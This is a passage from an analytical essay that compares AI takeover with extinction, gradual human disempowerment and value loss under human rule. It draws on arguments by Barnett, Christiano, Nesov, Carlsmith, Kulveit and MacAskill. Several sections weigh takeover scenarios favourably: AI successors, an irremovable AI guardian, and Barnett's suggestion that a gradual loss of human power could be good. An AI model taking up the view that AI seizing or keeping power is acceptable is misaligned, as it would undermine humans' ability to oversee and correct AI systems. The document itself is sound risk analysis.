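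Barnett also argues that misaligned systems would not be very alien, because developers train AI largely on human writing. The systems will probably acquire many human concepts of value, even if their preferences differ from those of humans. They might pursue utilitarian goals more than humans do. He concludes that, on a total utilitarian view, the value of alignment work is uncertain and plausibly close to neutral.

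### Where Greenblatt and Barnett part

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagreed with the argument in the comments on Barnett's essay. He expects nearly all the value in the future to come from deliberate attempts to create it, and very little from by-products of economic activity. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could produce far more value than the same computer designed to run a factory, even if the factory's control system happened to be conscious. The comparison therefore depends on how much computing power humans and AI systems would devote to creating good lives, and on how good those lives would be.

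Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect more from humans than from AI. People will have a very long time to reflect, with advice from much wiser minds, and he expects thoughtful people to largely converge on views like his. Altruists also don't need to be a majority. If people competing for status held 90 percent of resources, they might spend their share on fine land or beautiful stars, and altruists with the other 10 percent could buy most of the computing power cheaply. AI systems may come out of training with messy and specific values. Even if they wanted to create good experiences, Greenblatt thinks their idea of a good experience could easily be worth 100 times less to him per unit of computing power.

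Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether it comes from selfish or altruistic motives, so an AI system that gives itself intense pleasure adds as much to the total as one that creates another happy system. Greenblatt responded that selfish beings create too few others, and that ten billion people enjoying themselves would use the universe's resources very inefficiently. Barnett saw this as a point in favour of AI, because a vast population of AI systems could contain more wellbeing than a small population of very rich humans. Greenblatt didn't think either population would produce much wellbeing compared with computing power devoted to creating good lives on purpose. He also thought current training methods would probably give AI systems preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences.

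Barnett and Greenblatt disagree mainly about motives. Greenblatt sees a strong reason to think that humans would work harder than AI systems at creating good lives, and Barnett doesn't.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, joined the discussion with a toy model that makes part of Greenblatt's case precise. Suppose a million different sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts, and one of them is mine. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including mine, and gives each equal weight. An aligned AI system would therefore give my values a weight of 1 in 1,000. A misaligned system draws its own S sets at random. The chance that mine is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S:

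expected weight = (S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

However many sets the AI system draws, my values get 1,000 times less weight than under human control.

Barnett replied that the same reasoning would count against future generations. Their values are also unknown, and hardly anyone held utilitarian views 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah thought he shared far more background with future humans than with AI systems. People feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which probably helps explain why some become utilitarians. The model's weak point is that it draws the AI system's values at random, whereas Barnett argues that they are not random because the system is trained on human data.

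The two also had different systems in mind. By "unaligned", Barnett meant whatever companies would build without special alignment research. Developers would still train these systems to behave acceptably, and he compared them to employees who don't share all their employer's goals but are docile and fit into the surrounding culture. Shah remarked that this sounded like being fairly successful at alignment. The difference matters for ranking catastrophes because the AI systems in this case have killed everyone, which is evidence about their values. A docile, mostly human-like system is among the least likely to do that, so Barnett's optimism applies less to the systems that would remain on an Earth without humans than to AI systems in general.

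But Greenblatt and Shah were comparing an AI civilisation with a human one, and their argument could succeed even if an AI civilisation is better than nothing. A future worth one hundredth of the human alternative would be a terrible loss, but on an astronomical scale it would still contain an immense amount of value. Christiano guessed that misaligned AI systems flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 percent of the expected value lost by building them, and thought that further reflection could move his estimate down to zero or above 90 percent. Unless suffering predominates, a universe run by misaligned AI is most likely as good as a truly empty one or somewhat better.

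### Who else might have used the resources

A universe without humans might not stay empty. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* quotes Bostrom's 2009 remark that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth "to fill the vacancy". How likely that is depends on how humanity dies out. In *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, Harling (2020) contrasts an engineered pathogen that affects only humans with an asteroid large enough to kill every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Chimpanzees and other clever animals would survive the pathogen, whereas evolution would have much further to go to produce another intelligent species after the asteroid.

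Harling illustrates the effect with invented numbers. If the pathogen has a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity this century and the asteroid a 0.01 percent chance, the pathogen looks 100 times as important. But if the chance that intelligent life never returns is 70 percent after the pathogen and 95 percent after the asteroid, the probabilities of permanent loss are 0.7 percent and 0.0095 percent, which makes the pathogen about 74 times as important. Misaligned AI differs from both because a system that had eliminated humans would presumably stop any later species from becoming a rival.

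Another EA Forum contributor has tried to put values on these futures. The contributor assumes that a civilisation could make good use of the universe for 100 billion years, and that a human civilisation would create one unit of value per billion years, or 100 in total. If only humans die, the contributor assumes that another species on Earth would take half a billion years to reach human intelligence and then do 70 percent as well, for a total of about 70. If all life on Earth dies, aliens would arrive after 50 billion years and do 20 percent as well, for a total of 10. If an AI system spreads through space and prevents anyone else from creating value, the total would be zero.

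The contributor calls these inputs rough or wild guesses. The 70 is probably too high. Estimates of how long the Earth can support complex life range from about 500 to 600 million years, so if the average wait is half a billion years, there is a considerable chance that no successor appears in time. The successors might also build a misaligned AI of their own. The numbers are still useful for seeing how the order changes. The table compares an AI takeover with extinction from another cause, assuming that the AI systems take everything the latecomers would have used. Its left-hand column includes 0, which Soares expects; 1, from Greenblatt's factor of 100; and 25, from Christiano's guess.

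| Value of the AI civilisation (human future = 100) | Nobody else would come (0) | Aliens would come late (10) | Another species would evolve on Earth (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Takeover worse | Takeover worse | Takeover worse |
| 0 | Level | Takeover worse | Takeover worse |
| 1 | Takeover slightly better | Takeover worse | Takeover worse |
| 25 | Takeover better | Takeover better | Takeover worse |
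| 90 | Takeover better | Takeover better | Takeover better |

A reader of the contributor's estimate ranked the end of all life on Earth as worse than an AI catastrophe, without assigning numbers. The reader argued that an AI system would at least carry on some human thoughts and values, and that it might not treat aliens as it had treated humans. The table includes both this ranking and the reverse.

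Aliens could make a larger difference than the figure of 10 implies. Soares infers from humanity's early appearance in cosmic history that intelligent life probably evolves fairly readily, and that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. He estimates that the fate of the stars within about 250 million light-years depends on what humanity's AI systems do. If humans died in a pandemic, aliens could eventually settle that region. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so some of the arrivals would be no better than humanity's misaligned AI. But he expects aliens on average to be much better than nothing.

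Maxime Riché, who has written a series of posts on alien civilisations, estimates that they would recover at least 84 percent of the resources that Earth's civilisation would otherwise have used. This figure assumes evidential decision theory, which evaluates a choice partly by what it indicates about the choices of similar agents elsewhere. Riché also considers the hypothesis that other spacefaring civilisations would create about as much value as humanity's. If both are right, human extinction would lose only 16 percent of the potential value. An AI system that spread, created nothing of value and kept everyone else out would lose all of it, which is about six times as bad.

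The result depends on how much value the aliens would create. If they created only a fifth as much value from the same resources, extinction would be a loss of about 83 points, and the takeover would be only about 20 percent worse. Riché states the conclusion in the subtitle of one of the posts, "Lower Extinction-Risk Priority, Higher Alignment-Risk Priority".

A commenter asked whether releasing a misaligned AI was much the same as letting another civilisation take over. Riché answered that humanity and the aliens are better thought of as random draws from all the civilisations capable of spreading through space, and that aliens also have a chance of aligning their AI systems. Filling a region of space with an AI already known to be misaligned removes the chance that aliens will settle it with aligned AI.

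*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that if morally valuable aliens exist, human extinction is less of a special catastrophe, so people concerned with the long-term future should be more willing to gamble on technologies that could bring either utopia or destruction, such as AI and biotechnology. This reasoning works for an engineered virus, which would stay on Earth and not affect the aliens. It is harder to accept for AI, because an expanding AI system could take resources from the aliens whose existence was supposed to make the gamble acceptable.

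### Whether AI successors would be acceptable

Everything so far has taken an impartial point of view, but Barnett also describes two other positions. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now will think an AI takeover that kills everyone is as bad as an asteroid that does the same. So will someone who values the survival of the human species for its own sake, since neither outcome leaves any humans. On both views, it doesn't matter what the machines do with the galaxies afterwards.

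Barnett rejects attachment to the human species as a form of discrimination. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, which he doesn't consider far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades. Many people would find that hard to accept, possibly because they value a shared human future in a way his theory doesn't capture, rather than because they are confused about the facts.

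Christiano has more sympathy for AI successors than his corporate analogy suggests, but he separates the claim that people should care about the welfare of AI systems from the claim that they should be happy with whatever those systems choose to do. A conscious system could deserve kind treatment and still use the universe badly. Christiano worries that companies will be able to build systems so good at seeming to deserve sympathy that anyone who objects to giving them control looks like a monster. He also recognises the danger that people will be cruel to systems that do deserve sympathy.

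He calls an AI system a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. This standard is high enough that an AI civilisation could fail it and still be far better than an empty universe. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned future 100, the gamble is worth 90, so an AI civilisation worth 50 would fail.

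Christiano thinks it could be reasonable to trust some misaligned AI systems with the universe. His example, which he admits is implausible as an engineering plan, is a simulation of Earth in which evolution runs until it produces a civilisation. Its members would be AI systems in that they ran on a computer, but their history would resemble ours. He would want them to treat us well if the positions were reversed, so the golden rule gives him some reason to hand them control. Before doing so, he suggests testing whether they would make the same offer to a simulated civilisation of their own. He would still prefer aligned AI, because it would let people reflect before making an irreversible choice.

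One reader of Christiano's essay took an extremely permissive view. They would prefer a flourishing civilisation but thought even a paperclip maximiser wasn't that bad, because it would leave a permanent mark on the universe and our biological descendants might have equally strange values in a million years. Another reader asked why anyone should value a mark that nobody would ever see.

Greenblatt pointed out that the optimistic view of AI values seems to support a deliberate handover rather than a takeover by misaligned systems. If most of the possible value is missing under both humans and default AI systems, people could campaign for humanity to hand most resources to a carefully designed successor with widely acceptable moral views. By Akova's criteria, a handover that people had freely agreed to would also differ from a takeover in consent, design and legitimacy, even if similar machines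 ended up in charge. Akova argues that such features of the process can radically change how bad an extinction is. Someone can therefore consistently advocate AI successors and oppose an AI takeover.

### Findings about consciousness that would change the order

Many of these judgements would change if researchers knew which systems were conscious. Barnett relies partly on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of a mind at once. Strong evidence for that theory, and evidence that advanced AI systems have the structure it describes, would make it less likely that a universe of machines would lack consciousness.

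Shah, however, describes a reason that AI systems might lack feelings. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. Developers usually train AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its results. This happens separately from the system's own thinking, which never receives the reward as an input. Shah gives roughly a 20 percent chance that something like this is right, but calls the number very made-up. If researchers confirmed it, a highly capable AI civilisation without feelings would become much more plausible, and AI takeover would rank closer to an empty universe on views that count only experience. The ranking would shift less on views that also give moral weight to satisfied preferences, because a system might have preferences without being conscious.

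Discovering that AI systems were conscious wouldn't necessarily move takeover up the ranking, because they might suffer, which could make the outcome worse than an empty universe. Christiano also expects an AI system's preferences to matter much more than its own experience, because they would determine what happened to the rest of the universe. If it made large numbers of some object for its own reasons, and those objects turned out to have pleasant experiences, he still wouldn't expect much value, because nobody would be designing them to have good lives. On his view, evidence that AI systems want other minds to flourish would raise takeover's ranking more than evidence that AI systems are conscious.

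## How bad is it if people live on but AI systems hold power?

If misaligned AI kills everyone, the value of the outcome depends on what the AI systems do afterwards. If people live on, it also depends on their lives, which could be anything from miserable to more comfortable than any today.

Permanent disempowerment is the lasting loss of any real say over the future. It could happen suddenly, if AI systems seized power and spared the people they defeated. It could also happen gradually, without any AI system planning it, if people handed over one task after another until they could no longer take them back.

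### How people could lose power gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without them.

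In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of economic output, and workers' share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Businesses supply what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. AI could break this cycle by doing that work instead. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which speeds up the change.

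Workers could be at risk even while their pay was rising. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to treat at least some people well. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue rely less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could put every government in this position, and automated police and armies would replace the people who might refuse an order.

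The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that destroy their followers have usually died out, because their followers were the ones spreading them. If AI systems create, select and pass on most of a society's stories and opinions, an ideology could keep spreading while ruining the humans who live under it.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy institution to repair a failing one can simply move the problem. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they need, but they would depend on the government they used to fund, so leverage would shift from them to the state.

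People could lose power to different degrees. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks toward zero, and most economic activity may serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Entertainment in virtual worlds might be cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

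Relative disempowerment is the only kind that leaves people comfortable, and it might not last. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, expects gradual disempowerment by default even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is mostly a slow route to extinction and should rank close to it.

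*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to protect their influence. Well-aligned AI systems could also warn their users that a policy would take power away from people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose power even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, because anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. This is convincing for a single company but less so for governments, which can impose the same rule on all the companies in a country, although they also compete with one another.

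### Decisive and accumulative risk

A slow catastrophe could end in society's collapse rather than with AI systems in charge. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, causes extinction or an irreversible decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions could include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, none of which would be an existential catastrophe on its own.

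Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends in collapse, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* people could lose their influence without any collapse, even while the economy boomed and public services worked well. After the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, there might be no powerful AI systems left, and the survivors might control what remained. This would be an unrecovered collapse of civilisation rather than permanent disempowerment.

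Writers sometimes combine the two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But in its worked example, which follows the economic path, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to survive. Knowing how fast a catastrophe unfolds is useful for preventing it, but how it compares with extinction depends on whether people end up comfortable, destitute or dead.

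### Carlsmith's premise

Many arguments about AI risk treat any permanent loss of human power as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this a separate premise, the last of six. If the first five hold, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. Carlsmith is 95 percent confident that this would be an existential catastrophe, though he admits he hasn't thought about the premise very much.

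The sixth premise makes little difference to his total. Multiplying his probabilities for the first five premises gives about a 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment, and including the sixth reduces this to a 5.1 percent chance of catastrophe. A reader who gave the sixth premise only 50 percent would get 2.7 percent. In 2022 he raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith's 95 percent figure also covers a range of ways AI systems might disempower people, from peaceful ones, such as selling useful services, to mass destruction and even extinction. Someone could accept the figure because they expect most takeovers to be deadly, and still doubt that a takeover would be a catastrophe if the survivors were treated well.

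Carlsmith's own doubts concern what the AI systems would do with their power. If they had good goals, much less would be lost. He rejects some people's view that all highly intelligent minds will arrive at similar goals because those goals are objectively right. An AI system built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent, and he sees no reason why it would start trying to spread joy either. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents have strategic reasons to cooperate, but thinks it unwise to rely on this if the AI systems are much stronger than humans. He also mentions that the systems might be conscious, enjoy their lives or be partly aligned.

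Carlsmith restricts the premise to a loss of power that people didn't intend. He thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, might eventually be right, and that such systems might have just claims to political rights. He doesn't think humans have a "deep right to power" over them. He wants people to understand what is at stake before they decide whether to share power.

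Gradual disempowerment seems to fail Carlsmith's standard even though nobody is forced to do anything. People would make most of the individual choices willingly, such as buying a cheaper service or automating an office, but nobody would have chosen the combined result.

### One star out of 400 billion billion

Imagine that AI systems take over, leave the survivors the Sun and its planets, and use everything else for worthless goals of their own. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, and credits the figure to a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, which is only an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, the survivors' share of the stars is:

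1 / (4 × 10^9 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^−21

That is one star in 400 billion billion. With only 1 billion stars per galaxy, the share would still be just 2.5 × 10^−19.

On an unbounded view, value keeps growing with the number of good lives. If every star can support about the same number of good lives, a future in which the survivors keep only one star is almost as bad as extinction. Adding one in a billion billion to the chance that humanity keeps all the galaxies would then be worth 400 times as much as turning certain extinction into certain survival around one star.

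Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their descendants on Earth reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Those people were never going to use the other galaxies, so they lose almost nothing if they live about as well as they would have otherwise. They may gain if the AI systems cure their diseases.

| Outcome | Value on an unbounded view | Value to people on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity keeps all reachable resources | 1 | About 1 |
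| Survivors keep one star | 2.5 × 10^−21 | About 1 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 |

Bounded views, on which value approaches a ceiling, can put the one-star future almost anywhere between these extremes.

The unbounded column also assumes that the AI systems create nothing of value. If their use of the galaxies were worth 0.25 on this scale, in line with Christiano's guess, the loss would be 75 percent, and the survivors' star would still add almost nothing to the total. On the unbounded view, how bad a takeover is therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI systems do elsewhere, whether or not they spare people.

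### Disempowerment and the word "doom"

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for a "P(doom)", a probability that AI will lead to disaster. Nesov argued in 2025, in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, that this habit hides the possibility of disempowerment. Many people wouldn't call it doom if AI systems left humanity the Solar System, but losing nearly all the reachable galaxies fits Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. Someone can therefore consistently put doom at 20 percent and existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 percent. If "doom" means extinction, the difference of 70 to 78 percentage points is the probability that people survive but most of humanity's potential is lost. A listener who hears only the 20 percent may think the speaker is optimistic.

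In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a good future in which people can, if they wish, become far more capable than humans are now, with no hard limit on their importance. Without these distinctions, people talk past one another. For example, the objection that AI systems would care enough to keep humans alive responds to predictions of extinction but not to predictions of disempowerment.

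Nesov's readers disagreed about what the terms mean. One thought "existential risk" should mean extinction and "doom" should mean a bad future that people might survive. Another expected AI systems to manage the universe's resources better than people would and so worried about doom but not about existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

Another reader objected to the comparison itself, arguing that most people judge the future against the present and so find it absurd to group the violent death of everyone alive with the loss of galaxies that nobody owns. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov answers that humanity is the only known intelligent species in a position to claim these resources. Even if aliens exist, some part of the reachable universe is humanity's to take, and building a rival on Earth puts that part at risk. This shows that people have something to lose, but not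 that they have to care about losing it. Nesov's complaint about the word "doom" holds either way, because a probability of doom is of little use to a listener who doesn't know which outcomes the word covers.

Whether the one-star future counts as a catastrophe may depend on which threshold is used. One of Nesov's readers usually counts a loss as existential only if it exceeds about 99.999 percent of humanity's potential, because a future that realised 1 percent would still be astonishingly good. The one-star future loses far more than 99.999 percent, so it is a catastrophe by this relative standard. The same reader also suggests an absolute standard, on which a future is extremely poor if its total value is no more than 1,000 times that of the happiest billion lives in 2024. If 10 billion people at a time lived equally happy lives of 100 years, they would pass this mark after 10,000 years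 and reach 50,000 times that value after 500 million years. The one-star future is therefore not a catastrophe by the absolute standard if the survivors last long enough.

### Would AI systems spare people if it cost them almost nothing?

The one-star future would take so little of the AI systems' resources that even slight goodwill might bring it about. Christiano makes this point against Soares, who expects misaligned AI to care so little about people that it would kill them all. Christiano argues that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures have no power, so AI systems might too. A trillionth of the universe's resources would be enough, which is about 400 million stars on the figures above. But Christiano still gives about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

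Soares replies that human kindness can include wanting to change other creatures, not just to give them what they want. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if he could spend the money helping them become beings that understand friendship. An AI system that cared slightly about people might likewise remake them according to its own values, and they might consider the result as bad as death. Christiano thinks most would-be helpers would avoid this mistake. If the creatures could talk, the helper would ask them, learn that they didn't want to die or be transformed, and try something else.

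Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how rare kindness is. Yudkowsky, as Christiano understands him, thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and stay on good terms with allies, and that an artificial mind would be very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano answers that these accidents are a reason not to infer much from the human case, but they don't show that other processes seldom produce kindness.

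Nesov's view is closer to Christiano's. He notes that the species now threatened with extinction tend to take a lot of resources to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A superintelligence would have no use for humans and could look after them with a tiny part of its resources, so it would have no practical reason to treat them badly. It would still need to care about them slightly, which Nesov thinks it could learn from training on human writing. He compares this to people, who would probably be reluctant to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

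A reader answered with an analogy of Yudkowsky's. The sunlight Earth needs might be as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a few dollars are of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't hand everyone a few dollars. Nesov replied that a billionaire couldn't afford to meet every small request, whereas humanity as a whole is a single conspicuous case. But keeping people alive may take a larger share of an AI system's resources at the start. A system in a hurry to expand might want Earth's matter before it could reach any other star, and the people living there would be in the way.

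Nesov concedes that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restore humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, it is no better than extinction. People who were spared might not be better off either, because an AI system with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty.

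### A guardian that no one can remove

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems run the state so well that it looks benevolent. Crime and corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue. But the systems can prevent any protest, and the state no longer needs its citizens, so they have no protection if it stops serving them. In a more favourable version, an AI guardian keeps everyone safe, healthy and free to live as they like, but no one can ever remove it.

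The guardian might not stay benevolent. Suppose its goals have a 1 percent chance of changing for the worse each century, and nobody can correct them afterwards. The chance that it is still benevolent after 10,000 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. So even someone who values human control only as a safeguard has strong reasons to keep it.

A comparison of two imaginary worlds can test whether control also matters in itself. In both, the guardian stays benevolent forever and every life goes exactly the same way, but only in the first could people vote the guardian out, though they never want to. If only experiences count, the two worlds are equally good. Anyone who still prefers the world with the vote values control for its own sake, unless they are still worried about the guardian.

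Many people probably would prefer it, just as many adults would resent a trustee who could overrule all their decisions, even one who never did. But it is hard to believe that this loss alone is nearly as bad as everyone dying. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people already feel both disempowered and fine. Few individuals have much influence over the direction of civilisation, and most don't consider their lives ruined. They do belong to groups that can still change that direction, whereas under the guardian no group could, however large. Even so, most people would presumably choose life under the guardian over extinction without much hesitation.

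In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Barnett suggests that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost much of its influence in the industrial revolution, and people generally don't regard that as bad. The example shows that a group's decline can be good for the world, but it is less reassuring for the group itself. Former aristocrats lived on in societies that still needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

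Consent would only partly help. People who knowingly chose the guardian would meet Carlsmith's condition for giving up power, but their grandchildren would inherit a ruler they hadn't chosen and couldn't dismiss.

On an unbounded view, what the guardian does with the galaxies matters far more than whether anyone can remove it. An irremovable guardian that filled the reachable universe with lives people would endorse would lose almost none of the value. If it instead confined humanity to the Solar System and wasted the rest, nearly all the value would be lost, even if people could elect everyone who governed them on Earth. Nesov assumes that any lasting human future will have some form of superintelligent government, whether AI systems took over or people aligned them successfully. He considers the good futures to be those in which humanity has substantial resources and people can grow as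 capable as the AI systems in charge.

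## How much can be lost while people stay in charge and content?

Humanity could keep control of its AI systems, settle every galaxy within reach and have no serious complaints, yet realise only a small part of the value it could have. Value loss under human rule includes the desired dystopias that Ord describes, in which most people want the system they live under. It also includes futures that few people today would call dystopias. Nobody in those futures has to be miserable or oppressed, so the case for calling them a great loss depends entirely on what could have existed instead.

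### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile*, the best-known version of this argument, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he couldn't understand. But he thinks that valuable things appear only because someone who values them works to create them, so even that future would depend on values that people have now.

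His examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind that never gets bored finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the right feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, constantly feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this one is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

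*Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, compares such losses to dialling a phone number. A caller who gets nine of ten digits right does not reach someone 90 percent similar to their friend.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a product of our evolution. He expects most possible goal-directed minds to explore only as long as exploring is efficient, then repeat the best option they have found. A reader objected that variety is often the best strategy, citing an irregular search pattern that both coastguards and fruit flies use. That is a good reason to expect any capable mind to search widely, but not to expect it to want novelty after the search is over.

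Yudkowsky concedes that not every missing value would ruin everything, and partial success could keep much of what matters. Misjudging a value's importance may do far less damage than leaving it out. As an invented example, suppose a society divides 100 units of resources between novelty and joy, and the value of the result is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. The best split is even, which gives √(50 × 50) = 50. A society that overrates novelty and splits its resources 70 to 30 gets √(70 × 30), or about 46, which is 92 percent of the best result. A society that forgets joy and puts everything into novelty gets 0.

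Another reader of the essay pointed out that the argument applies fully only if a single AI system quickly outstrips everyone else and imposes one set of values on the whole future. If many people with different values share the future, a group that leaves out a value spoils only its own part. People who stay in charge also start with the full set of human values and are unlikely to lose their sense of boredom by accident. Fragility is therefore a stronger reason to fear misaligned AI than to fear human rule. Showing that humans could lose most of the value by themselves takes a different argument.

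### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill makes that case in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, two of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, as a share of the best feasible future. Failing to survive counts as roughly zero, so:

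expected value ≈ S × F

MacAskill illustrates this with a survival probability of 80 percent and a flourishing level of 10 percent, which are close to his own views.

| Case | Surviving × flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.80 × 0.10 | 0.08 | |
| All risk to survival removed | 1.00 × 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flourishing raised to 12.5 percent | 0.80 × 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
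| Flourishing raised to 100 percent | 0.80 × 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Raising flourishing by 2.5 percentage points is worth as much as removing every risk to survival, and perfecting flourishing is worth 36 times as much. If survival were at 99 percent and flourishing at 1 percent, perfecting flourishing would be worth 9,801 times as much as removing every risk to survival.

Perfecting flourishing gains S × (1 − F), and perfecting survival gains (1 − S) × F, so flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. Survival is the larger problem for a pessimist who thinks that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving and would then do half as well as possible. For this person, perfect flourishing would gain 0.05 and certain survival would gain 0.45. MacAskill accepts that his argument doesn't work for people who consider disaster very likely.

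In the model, a disappointing future worth 0.10 is still better than extinction, which is worth 0. Value loss looks like the larger problem because it is likely and so much is missing when it happens. Extinction looks smaller partly because the future it would prevent is expected to be poor.

MacAskill adds an argument he credits to the economist Philip Trammell. If a world would have gone extinct without somebody's work, it was probably badly coordinated or vulnerable. Its future is therefore likely to be worse than average, so saving it is worth less than the simple multiplication implies. The same argument doesn't reduce the value of work on flourishing, because there is little reason to think such work succeeds mainly in worlds that are about to end.

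### How a happy world could miss most of what is possible

Most of the argument depends on the 10 percent. To test that figure, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer. Many people would assume such a world achieves most of what is possible.

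Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the present has comparable faults, such as animal farming, which makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. That suffering could cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. People with other moral views see different catastrophes. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions each year, and many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith or none. Each group thinks the world has lost a large part of its value because of a single flaw.

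A rich and free society could make similar mistakes about matters that hardly arise today. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several:

- **Population.** For total utilitarians, a small population of very happy people might miss almost all the possible value. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above some positive threshold, so people who hold them could consider a vast population of pleasant but short lives worse than nothing.
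- **Digital beings.** If people own digital minds as they own software, those minds may have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take control of society, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values have special importance.
- **Wellbeing.** A future full of machines in constant bliss would be close to ideal if only pleasant experience matters. It would lose nearly everything if a good life also requires friendship, knowledge and achievement.
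- **Space.** If whoever arrives first can claim a star system, a few people could end up with most of the universe. If everyone gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many shares may go to waste.

They don't say which answers are right, but argue that there is often no safe choice that people of all reasonable moral views would accept. Some errors would also be hard for a society to detect in itself, because people might engineer themselves or their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

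One unsolved problem could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose a society scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, each rated from 0 to 1. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a future to the life of a person for whom everything is going well except for severe depression.

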